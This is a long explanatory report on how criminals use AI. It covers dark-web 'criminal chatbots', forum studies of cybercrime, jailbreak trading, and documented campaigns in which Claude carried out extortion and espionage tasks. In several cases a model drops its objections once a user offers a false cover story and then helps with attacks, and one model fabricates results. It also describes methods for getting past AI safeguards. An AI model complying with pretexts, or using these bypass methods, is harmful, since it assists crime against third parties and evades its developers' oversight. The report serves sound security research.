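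An answer could pass these checks and still be useless. Two security professionals examined 30 pieces of code that had passed and found that four did nothing malicious. Most of the rest had a recognisable criminal purpose, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. Antivirus programs often miss code simply because it is new, so a clean result from VirusTotal does not mean a program is sophisticated.

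The chatbots did much worse when asked to attack a particular flaw. Lin and colleagues asked for programs that would exploit two published weaknesses in a piece of call-centre software, then installed the vulnerable version as a target. The nine products wrote 50 programs, but only 22 compiled and none worked. Over a third of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and the same number only fetched the web page about it. Seven of the chatbots' programs succeeded against WebGoat, a deliberately weak system that students use for practice.

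For the phishing material, the researchers recruited 83 American adults online and showed each nine emails and nine websites. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, but only 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbots' emails tended to demand personal details or money urgently, while more of the older ones invited a reply or attached an invoice. Participants were generally suspicious, doubting genuine emails in 93 of 250 responses, and they could not see the sender's address or the web address. The results were still poor for products that sellers advertised as phishing tools.

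Lin and colleagues also compared the chatbots' output with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages from real attacks, all collected after ChatGPT's release, and found no close match. This is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using the products, because a model's output varies each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

By March 2024, only four of the nine products still worked. OpenAI had withdrawn the two Davinci models in January, which disabled WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, and two other products no longer had websites. But 24 of the 25 adverts were still online, so a newcomer would have found many offers for chatbots that no longer existed.

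All of this evidence dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a criminal chatbot could produce now. The study is still useful for understanding how sellers put these products together, because researchers who have analyzed newer ones keep finding the same design.

### The name becomes a brand

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after its developer ended the project. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found criminal shops selling an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3. CyberScoop uses "WormGPTs" as a general term for chatbots that sellers assemble from open-source models and other tools. Nobody can enforce a trademark on an illegal product, so any seller can use the name that news coverage made famous in 2023.

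In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two chatbots advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, a forum known for trading stolen data. The first, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The second, advertised by a different account in February 2025, was the Grok-based product mentioned earlier. The Record reports that its system prompt defined the chatbot's character and instructed Grok to bypass its own safeguards. According to SOCRadar, neither seller had done any new training, but Cato's researcher still found both chatbots largely uncensored.

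In 2026, SOCRadar bought access to another chatbot called WormGPT from an ordinary public website. The company paid in cryptocurrency, dealt with a bot and then a person who spoke little English, and got access through Telegram in about an hour. It called the experience "mediocre at best". The chatbot wrote a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, but similar scripts were easy to find online. It also wrote a working imitation of Google's sign-in page. Its ransomware hardly worked, although SOCRadar thought it might serve as a starting point.

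Buyers of these services also risk being exposed. In February 2026, someone posted what they said was the customer database of another WormGPT website, with the email addresses, payment data and subscription records of more than 19,000 users. If the data is genuine, police and blackmailers can now identify people who paid for an anonymous criminal service.

Other sellers have used new names. The makers of Xanthorox announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and were advertising it on forums by February 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* covers a darknet assistant of that name, which a security firm discovered in September 2025.

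Kriminal, which ThreatDown examined in 2026, has five subscription levels, from free to $99 a month, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. The seller also offers dossiers compiled from public information at 55 to 90 cents each, and analyses of cryptocurrency payments at 12 cents. Customers can use an unrestricted mode to write attack code, and can connect Kriminal to ordinary programming tools. The seller insists that the product is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown found from its code and system prompt that it is. The evidence that Kriminal uses Grok is stronger than the evidence that it uses Claude, which the code lists without showing how the seller got access to it.

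Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that the lack of safeguards in Luciferus, the other 2026 service described earlier, lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. Sophos' researchers never ran the code they obtained, so their test does not show how much lower the barrier is.

### Inside one service

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and researchers at ITMO University obtained the leaked source code of a chatbot that its seller had advertised as hacking software. The newspaper Kommersant summarised their findings on 1 December in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

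More than 4,000 people had registered for the chatbot, but only about 200 had paid. It ran on an open-weight model from Mistral AI, probably the small Mistral-7B, which CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists among its subjects. The system prompt instructed the model to act like an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity, so customers mostly got retellings of material they could have read for free.

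The seller had also advertised an automatic scanner for open ports, the points where a computer accepts network connections, and a tool for writing polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to avoid detection. The researchers had the source code and found that neither function existed. Their finding is much firmer than one based on a few test questions, which can show that a chatbot failed to do something but rarely that nobody ever built the function.

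The leak does not show how much the seller earned. Коммерсантъ reports that similar products cost between $60 and $700. At those prices, 200 customers who each paid once, for example, would have brought in between $12,000 and $140,000. CNews puts ordinary subscriptions at only $20 to $50, which would lower the total to between $4,000 and $10,000. Repeat payments would raise any of these figures. WormGPT brought in $28,325 from what its developer said were 200 customers, which suggests that the lower half of the range is more realistic.

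The leak also shows that user numbers can be misleading. Fewer than one in twenty registered users had paid, and many of the others may have only been looking around. The same could be true of the 19,000 users in the WormGPT database, though its records include payments.

### Who is deceived, and why people keep buying

Sellers deceive their customers in two ways. Customers of the leaked service paid for functions that did not exist. Kriminal's customers apparently reach a capable model, but the seller misleads them about where it comes from. They may be satisfied with the answers, but they pay a middleman for a model that xAI offers directly, and they may not realise that xAI can cut off their access.

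The adverts misled journalists and the public as well, especially in 2023, when many reports treated an advert alone as evidence of a new criminal capability. A reader of Krebs' article complained that articles about the "scary" WormGPT were driving up its sales, and the later trade in the name suggests he was at least partly right.

The market for these weak products persists partly because many buyers are beginners who have not learned to avoid them. They see few warnings beside the adverts and have no legal recourse. They also can't judge quality by price, as the 2023 tests showed. Sellers have little reason to spend months on a better model, because they would have trouble convincing anyone that it was better.

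The seller's costs are also so low that he can profit from a few customers. A wrapper takes little work to build, an open-weight model is free to download, and with a stolen API key, someone else is billed for the use of a mainstream model. If a product gets a bad reputation, he can launch another under a new name. The leaked service had a couple of hundred customers even though 95% of its visitors decided against paying.

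Buyers may have sensible reasons to take the risk. Lin and colleagues found a ready-made computer worm on sale for $399, twice the monthly price of the most expensive chatbot. To someone with no skills, $20 for a tool that might write malware on demand can look like a reasonable gamble. Some products also give buyers what they mainly want, which is answers without refusals or a link to their own accounts. Still, forum members have become more sceptical, and many now prefer to jailbreak mainstream models themselves.

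Sellers could improve their chatbots by replacing a weak model with a much stronger open-weight one, while keeping the same website, system prompt and advert. Positive Technologies and its partners estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks 5 to 13 months later. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concludes that criminals still depend on exploiting legitimate models, which gives AI companies some power over them. When OpenAI withdrew two old models, three criminal chatbots stopped working. However, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a seller has already downloaded.

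## What cybercrime forum members do with AI: the Cambridge study

Adverts and leaked code show little about what people do with AI once they have it. The most extensive evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who read thousands of discussions on underground forums. Hughes works at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and the colleagues include Collier at the University of Edinburgh and Thomas at the University of Strathclyde. They found that forum members are keenly interested in AI, but that it has changed most kinds of cybercrime very little. Their message to industry is "don't panic yet", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

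### Choosing what to read

The Cambridge centre maintains CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. The forums cover topics ranging from general hacking to stolen accounts, video game cheats and romance scams, and anyone can join them. Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They then discarded threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.

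That number overstates how much members discuss AI, because the search terms included words as common as "model". The researchers used software to group the threads by subject, and counted only 11 of the 122 resulting groups as being about AI. None of the 11 gained more than 100 threads in a month. The software left many threads ungrouped, including 44% of those on six boards that one forum had set aside for AI, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

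The researchers chose threads to read in three ways. They drew 300 at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 from the subject groups. For the rest, they had a small open-weight model give each of the 97,895 threads one of five labels and pick out those about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.

| Label | Threads | Share |
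|---|---|---|
| Something else | 95,292 | 97.3% |
| Member uses vibe coding | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| General discussion of vibe coding | 432 | 0.4% |
| AI has changed how the member works | 244 | 0.2% |
| AI has helped the member overcome a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |

The researchers most wanted the threads with the last two labels, which should have come from people for whom AI had made a real difference. But when they read those threads, they found that the labels were almost always wrong. They had checked the model's work on 100 threads beforehand and found it acceptable, but fewer than five of those had either label. About 80% of the threads the model picked out did concern AI or vibe coding, so Hughes and colleagues ignored the labels, pooled the 2,603 threads and judged the contents themselves.

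The model also selected a disproportionate number of long, detailed threads about programming, because it was instructed to look for them, and it missed other uses of AI that were far more common in the random samples. The researchers write that its selection alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. Threads chosen by the model make up four-fifths of the 3,203 in the main sample, so any judgement about what is common depends heavily on the other 600 and on more than 20,000 further discussions that one of the researchers read.

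Peer reviewers approved the study before a workshop in June 2026. The researchers later extended it to 10 July and read another 575 threads to see what had changed that year.

### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues compared the forums with two imagined futures, one for the greatest change they thought plausible and one for the least.

They call the first the "stand-alone complex", after the *Ghost in the Shell* anime series. In it, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do the work of a whole criminal gang. One person could buy such a system and collect the income while it managed infected computers, attacked websites and moved the money. If the forums were heading that way, members would be selling agents for these jobs and swapping advice on how to run them. They would also be fighting over a limited supply of infected computers and servers.

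In the smaller change, "vibercrime" (named after vibe coding), AI helps individuals write programs but leaves the business of cybercrime as it was. Experienced programmers manage more projects at once, and beginners build things they could not have built before. Signs of this change would be newcomers showing off working tools, followed by a glut of poorly made products that their makers could not fix.

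### Criminal chatbots as entertainment

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums, and many members asked for free access. Yet Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether or how anyone used the chatbots. Even WormGPT never came up in more than 25 threads in a month. Talk of such chatbots has declined since early 2024, and members now mostly discuss jailbreaking mainstream models.

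The researchers think the chatbots' main role was social. Newcomers to hacking have long bought trivial criminal services, installed the operating system that professional security testers use, or looked for fake torture broadcasts on the dark web. These activities let them feel part of a hacking scene and give them something to talk about, but have little to do with committing crimes. Asking for a WormGPT login and speculating about what it could do served a similar purpose.

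Members' wish for company also limits how far chatbots can replace the forums. A chatbot can explain a hacking technique, but it can't introduce a newcomer to people who will respect him for learning it. One member wrote in late 2025 that there were plenty of websites for talking to a chatbot and that he came to the forum for "human interaction". Several forums had tried to use AI to revive interest, and a member of one complained that "no-one is asking for this". Hughes and colleagues conclude that other accounts overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors.

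Jailbreaking fits more easily into this culture. One member described it as social engineering, the hackers' term for tricking people into giving something away, but with an AI as the victim. People who already admired that skill could feel they were practising it by jailbreaking.

### Who gains from AI-written code

Beginners got little out of AI because they often did not know what to ask for, and when a program failed, they could not tell which part had broken. In early 2025, one member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software. Another replied that if the next generation of malware came from work like this, a security analyst could finish work after an hour.

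AI did help members who could already program, mostly with writing ordinary code. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts to download his email and list the subject lines before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many success stories came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a model discovering a new security flaw, meaningfully improving malware or making it harder to detect. They also warn that people judge their own productivity badly, and cite an early 2025 experiment in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it.

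The Cambridge researchers argue that beginners got poor results because programming was seldom what held them back. Since the 2000s, sellers have turned difficult criminal tools into services. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can rent the attack, and much other cybercrime relies on scripts that have circulated for years. A chatbot that writes code therefore helps with a problem most beginners could already avoid. It helps them less with finding customers, getting the money out or stopping a platform from closing their accounts.

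This explanation works best for common, cheap crimes. Somebody who wants to break into a particular company cannot rent services for every step, so AI might make more difference there. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes one such case. It shows that amateurs can benefit from AI, but not how many do. Hughes and colleagues accept that striking individual cases exist, but argue that some are experiments that nobody turns into large-scale crime.

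Forum members disagree about how much AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes a member who thought it had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails, while good malware still took advanced knowledge. He then wondered whether he was only trying to protect his job. A member of a French forum with some experience wrote that AI "democratises crime, and not just a little." He called it a huge time saver and worried about beginners getting the same tools.

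Experienced hackers have an interest in saying that skill still matters, because their standing on the forums depends on it. Hughes and colleagues noticed members arguing that only people with real hacking skills could use AI properly, and they interpret this partly as a defence of the old hierarchy. Beginners' complaints are better evidence that skill still matters, since a newcomer gains nothing by admitting that he can't get a program to work.

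### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI was most useful in businesses that members had already automated because each victim or visitor brought in so little money. Some members fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from the adverts. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed on people asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of clicking on links. They responded by having AI write more pages. One suggested copying a directory of local doctors and getting a model to turn each entry into sentences, to produce hundreds of pages. Others sold AI-written e-books on subjects such as cryptocurrency. Such schemes might bring in a few hundred dollars a week, and most still involved much tedious copying, pasting and editing.

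Some members had started trying to use posts on Reddit and similar sites to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to recommend their businesses. One said he owned more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used for his subject, but admitted that this had not brought him any visitors.

Romance fraudsters, and people who sell sexual chat while posing as someone else, used AI to write to many people at once, to hold richer conversations with a few valuable targets, or to generate images that would pass identity checks on social media sites. In early 2025, one seller described answering messages in a cloned voice in real time and, in very specific cases, making video calls with a fake face. Other members doubted that cloned voices worked that well. The researchers found little about deepfakes in frauds against companies beyond speculation and links to news stories.

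Widespread automation has also made real people more valuable. One member who worked with a real woman was advised to advertise that she was genuine and charge more, because customers now expected to be talking to agencies and bots. Some sellers have moved back towards slower, manual conversations for this reason.

Fraudsters seldom need a jailbreak for this kind of work, because a message to a romance scam victim can look like any other love letter, and a spam page about local doctors looks harmless.

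### Safeguards as friction

Refusals matter more when the request itself is suspicious. Forum members had some early successes with jailbreaking, but since late 2024 most methods have stopped working within a week. Discussion has shifted to established jailbreaks for offline models. These keep working, but the models give worse answers than online ones.

Hughes and colleagues argue that this is enough to prevent a good deal of crime. A jailbreak that works for an afternoon is enough for someone with a single forbidden question, but someone running a business on a model needs it to answer every day, perhaps thousands of times. Each time the jailbreak fails, the business stops until somebody finds another, and most of these businesses make too little money to absorb the cost. Safeguards can therefore keep misuse small even if a determined person can get past any of them. The researchers compare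 this to "whack-a-mole" policing, in which illegal services soon reappear after officers close them, but the closures still make taking part more expensive. They also note that people were paying others to make sexual images with AI, which suggests that safeguards had stopped at least some customers from making the images themselves.

Threads from other forums support the claim that some safeguards are a real obstacle. Members quoted by Dupont and colleagues regarded Claude as especially hard to jailbreak and DeepSeek as easy. In May 2025, somebody offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. Another user replied that it would be difficult, since Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one.

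But jailbreaks are probably less scarce than they appear on open forums, because members may keep the best ones private, as some Discord users tried to do in 2023.

It is also hard to say how much of the calm on the forums is due to safeguards. Hughes and colleagues' findings suggest two other causes: beginners already had scripts that worked, and the most successful uses of AI needed no jailbreak. Even without refusals, many members might still prefer the old scripts. The friction argument is most convincing for tasks where a frontier model would help and an offline model would not, and it will weaken if offline models catch up.

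### What changed in 2026

From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They used it overwhelmingly to write the ordinary programs that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many more members now had AI-written programs too tangled to maintain.

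Members who did finish a program often could not sell it. Everyone else had the same tools, so prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. In one fairly typical discussion of money, members mentioned low-paid manual work that supplemented their income from fraud. Anxiety about jobs had been growing since mid-2025, and *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos found the same fear on the forums it watches. Hughes and colleagues suggest that mass layoffs could push skilled programmers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may matter more than anything criminals do with AI, though the forum threads do not yet contain much evidence for it.

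Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an increase since January in offers to hire or team up with specialists who could make AI work. Some of these offers came from members known for recruiting programmers and social engineers. The Cambridge researchers also saw new requests for small services, such as removing the watermarks that AI companies add to images.

Jailbreaks grew more elaborate. The prompts of 2023 required only a chat window, but one jailbreak from the second quarter of 2026 required models from two companies and a separate program for analysing software. Fake offers of access to Claude became more common, and some sellers advertised upgrades to its more expensive plan. Buyers do not seem to have become much more careful. Sophos observed two sellers of AI access who quickly attracted interest and endorsements despite being new to the forums.

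Some members discussed agents, mostly for dull administrative tasks and running bots. Members also discussed racks of real mobile phones, which help bots get past platforms' device checks. This falls well short of the scenario of a criminal gang in a box. The fragile programs and crowded market are closer to vibercrime, but even that scenario involves beginners gaining new abilities, and most apparently have not.

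### What open forums can miss

The most serious objection to these findings is that successful criminals may not post on open forums. Hughes and colleagues had no access to invitation-only groups, and they acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. A person making good money with AI also has little reason to tell competitors how. Sophos also says of its own research that some criminals may prefer to experiment quietly.

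Hughes and colleagues reply that they would have expected much more evidence if AI had greatly helped people commit crimes. Someone would be selling tools, guides or lessons to those who couldn't work out the methods themselves. When earlier criminal tools were hard to use, people made money by helping customers set them up, and that trade grew into the services that criminals rent today. Forum members also gain status by demonstrating new techniques, and the word "AI" is useful in adverts.

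This argument is reasonable, but the study's own findings weaken it. Some members asked for AI-driven bots that could browse marketplaces in a human-like way, and others told them to use the agents that mainstream companies already sell. No market for such bots developed on the forums because those agents already met the need. If criminals can get what they need from an ordinary Claude subscription, a lack of specialist products is weak evidence about how many are using it. The argument is stronger for tasks that mainstream models refuse, because somebody could charge for a way around the refusal.

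Dupont and colleagues provide a partial test, because they had access to more exclusive forums. They used data from Flare, a company that sells intelligence about online threats and employs one of the three researchers. A search of its collection for the first seven months of 2025 returned 12,707 threads on AI and its malicious uses. They excluded threads about sexual images, among others, and selected 163. Nearly half came from XSS and Exploit, which vet their members or admit them by invitation.

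These threads broadly resembled those in the Cambridge archive. Members most often discussed mainstream models, and many doubted that AI could write good malware. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still at the stage of experimental curiosity. They rated about 32% of the threads as technically advanced, so the sceptics were not all beginners. But in March 2025, members of Exploit successfully asked for a separate AI section, and one called AI "an integral part of our work". The researchers add that even on these forums people may keep their best knowledge to themselves, and that some posts may come from security analysts posing as criminals.

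A much larger count covers Dread, an English-language darknet forum that resembles Reddit. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine of its fraud and hacking boards, dating from 2018 to January 2026. They searched for AI-related terms and found them in only 1,102 items, or 0.3%. Of these, 62% were on the hacking board. The board about exploiting banks had three, and the one about laundering money had five. They write that AI "saturates" the boards where members share knowledge, but that word seems too strong, since the terms appeared in about 1% of posts and comments on the hacking board and less elsewhere.

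The Dread figures fit the Cambridge finding that AI has had little effect on the later stages of fraud. But they can't confirm it, because a word search only finds what people write about. Someone who has ChatGPT polish every message to a victim may see no reason to mention it.

Other security companies have reported a bigger change. In Muncaster (2026), *Infosecurity Europe*, Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon describes a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. In spring 2026, Sophos also found several products on English-language markets whose sellers mentioned AI, including a platform that supposedly used machine learning to sort stolen company data. Sophos had not tested any of them. One was a well-known attack tool with a new connection to Claude, which Sophos thought added convenience more than new ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into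 Pentest Platform*, reports a more substantial product, a commercial hacking tool that runs on jailbroken Claude models. Hughes and colleagues said they would expect to see this kind of product if AI were making a real difference. Mascellino's report appeared eleven days after their data ends.

Sophos' researchers found much scepticism about AI on forums in 2023. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* described only a small shift, with a handful of people using AI for spam and for gathering public information. Together with the two academic studies, these findings make it fairly safe to say that AI had not transformed the ordinary forum economy by mid-2026. These sources provide little evidence about skilled groups that work in private.

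### Why sellers keep launching criminal chatbots

New criminal chatbots still appear regularly, even though forum members discuss them less. Sophos saw an advert for one called Apex AI in April 2026, and Luciferus and Kriminal attracted attention that summer. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads from 2025, but only six of them came up more than twice. Some disappeared after a few months because nobody was interested.

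Sellers launch products based on what they hope to earn, while forum discussion depends more on what buyers think of them. Because a wrapper costs so little to build, a seller may try launching one even when most members are bored or suspicious. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont warns that "advertising does not mean adoption". He still thinks researchers should track the share of criminal products advertised as using AI, as a rough sign of where the market is going.

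Some of the trade has also moved to places that the Cambridge archive may not cover. According to SecureWorld, Kriminal has a public website that Google indexes, with a price list and a checkout page that imitates the payment company Stripe. Customers can therefore buy it without visiting a forum. Luciferus was on sale on Exploit, which has a more select membership than the open forums that Hughes and colleagues read.

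Threads about using AI to write articles also declined after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that members had by then learned to do it well and had less to ask. They interpret the decline in talk about criminal chatbots as a sign of failure. Members had shared methods and successes while learning to automate articles, but hardly anyone ever described a success with a criminal chatbot.

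Better safeguards may even help sellers of underground AI tools. The security company ReliaQuest finds that much of the underground AI market focuses on selling access, because building an effective attack tool is expensive and difficult. When free jailbreaks stop working after a few days, a subscription to an AI advertised as never refusing becomes more attractive. As Markovic reported, the seller of Luciferus offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

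## Skilled attackers and jailbroken frontier models

On 13 March 2026, a new member of a Russian-language cybercrime forum who called himself Trim posted a guide to bypassing the safeguards of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models. He said his income depended on these methods, and by June he had built them into a product. Customers of criminal chatbots often accept a weak model because the seller promises that it never refuses, but Trim wanted a strong model and was willing to work around its refusals.

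### From tutorial to attack tool

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim's guide listed six ways to bypass Claude's refusals, one of which Trim claimed worked 90% of the time. If Claude still refused, readers could try one of three Chinese models, or rent a powerful server for $3 an hour and run an uncensored model on it. Trim also told them where to buy a Claude API key for $4. He charged nothing for the guide because he was new to the forum and wanted to earn members' trust.

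On 21 June Trim announced AI Pentest Checker, which looks for weaknesses in a website, tries to confirm them and writes a report. Fourteen ordinary security tools do the scanning. Claude Opus 4.8, with a system prompt that Trim had modified, works on the most serious findings, and the Chinese model GLM-5 explains how to exploit them. Trim advertised a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first fifty testers, published a gallery of scans, and looked for partners to help him make money.

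Like a criminal chatbot, the product puts the seller's system prompt on top of somebody else's model. But it does a specific job, and a buyer can check its scans against a real website. A penetration tester could lawfully use the same kind of tool on a client's site, but Trim was offering his to a cybercrime forum.

Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, calls the platform "commercially deployed", but a seller who gives away fifty keys and looks for partners may not have any paying customers yet. Maor does not say how many buyers or victims there are, and the success rate and the ten-minute reports are Trim's own claims. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, writes that the criminal community had begun testing and spreading the bypass. Maor's published evidence for this is one detailed reply from a forum member who confirmed that the methods worked, which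 is more confirmation than most criminal chatbots receive.

Trim said he had adapted his system prompt from a leaked one for Fable 5, a more capable Anthropic model. Maor considers the leak a significant escalation because he thinks Fable's absolute prohibitions come mainly from its system prompt. This seems exaggerated, since a leaked prompt reveals nothing about the model's training or its filters. Copying Fable's instructions also doesn't give Opus any of Fable's abilities.

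Maor does not mention a response from Anthropic, and Trim does not appear in the hacking cases that the company published in September. Banning an account would probably not have stopped him for long if he could buy another key for $4.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

AI developers can see much more than forum readers because they have records of what people asked their models to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. At least 17 may have been affected within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

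The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on the user's computer. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped steal passwords during live break-ins, and disguised the attacker's software as Microsoft tools. It also sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

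The human supplied the goal, the preferred methods and the rules for ranking targets in a file of standing instructions. The file also contained a cover story that the user tested networks under official contracts. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the operation. It banned the accounts and began building a filter for this kind of activity.

Anthropic detected the second operation, an espionage campaign, in mid-September 2025, and believes the group behind it worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

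The spies had built software that passed tasks to several copies of Claude at once. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and judged which data was worth taking. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking at a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes to approve what to keep.

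Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure measures activity better than importance, since a quick human decision, such as choosing the right target, may contribute more than hours of automated network scanning. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the spies had to check its results.

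They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software also gave it small technical tasks without the context that would have revealed an attack. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

### The operations of 2026

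Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of its hacking cases.

| Who acted | What the model did | What people did | Targets and victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and refined the automated steps | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least eight |
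| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Explored victims' systems, wrote tools, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Several companies, plus thousands of one supplier's customers |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws and wrote code to exploit them | Set up the research and took part in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted; at least three breached |
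| Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them unsupervised | Set the limits for each target and sought ransoms | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped write an exploit and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and directed the agents | 42 organisations targeted; at least 14 breached |

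One ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The Russian spies used AI agents to keep their malware hidden. The agents checked whether security products could detect it and kept changing it until they no longer did. Attackers used to need time to build new malware, so each new detection slowed them down. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

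News coverage made some of these operations sound smaller and more amateurish than they were. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) attributes the Chinese operation to two undergraduates. Anthropic identified two members of the group as undergraduates, but the group also had other members. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

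Anthropic does not explain how it detected these five operations. It also describes no jailbreak in any of them, though there may have been one. All five used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and says that their safeguards greatly reduce what the models will do for an attacker. The safeguards may well explain why it found none, but it could also have missed some.

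Google Cloud has reported a different use of AI, in malware that queries a language model while running. In June 2025, the Russian state hacking group APT28 was using a program that posed as an image generator while it sent requests to Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and received commands for stealing documents. The hackers had written a conventional malicious program and used the model only to generate these commands. A request for commands that collect files can look like routine computer administration, so the hackers may not have needed a jailbreak either.

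### Jailbreaks, cover stories and ordinary requests

Trim used jailbreaks in the full sense, while the extortionist and the Chinese spies of 2025 mostly lied about who they were. Such a lie is also a simple jailbreak if it is meant to prevent a refusal, but it is much harder to block, because an honest penetration tester would say the same thing. A developer can train a model to recognise the DAN prompt without inconveniencing many people, but a model that refused everyone who mentioned a security contract would turn away the people who find and fix flaws.

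The attackers often did not need to lie, because someone who wants help debugging a program, understanding an unfamiliar cloud service or organising a database can usually get it by asking. The activist's search engine for stolen records is built much like any other search engine, and is harmful because of the records it contains.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied records that coding tools such as Claude Code leave on their users' computers. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, it reports that attackers seldom needed an elaborate jailbreak. They usually just claimed to have permission, and the models complied.

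One person asked for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model wrote the basic tool and began to object only when it emerged that the "home network" included nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The AI called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection when he claimed that the recipients were former users of his website. Talos found evidence against this claim in his own lists, which included an online grocer's customers and a set of gamers.

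Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little. Its evidence may exaggerate the problem, because a person whom a model refuses at once leaves a short log and no attack tool, and so is less likely to attract a researcher's attention. The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them where Talos could collect them. But they do show that a cover story can work without much skill, and that a model may detect the deception only after completing most of the task.

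Anthropic has started checking some of these claims. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a programme that verifies security professionals before letting them use the company's models for riskier work. Anthropic automatically blocks other requests, such as those for ransomware, on its most capable models. Verification is a sensible answer to cover stories because it requires attackers to prove their claims, but it also makes verified accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic says some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside testers and trusted access programmes.

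### Why these attackers want the strongest models

Trim's choice of models shows that avoiding refusals was not his top priority. He knew how to run an uncensored model, but he recommended one to others only for cases where Claude refused. In his own product, he assigned the hardest work to Claude and the report-writing to GLM-5.

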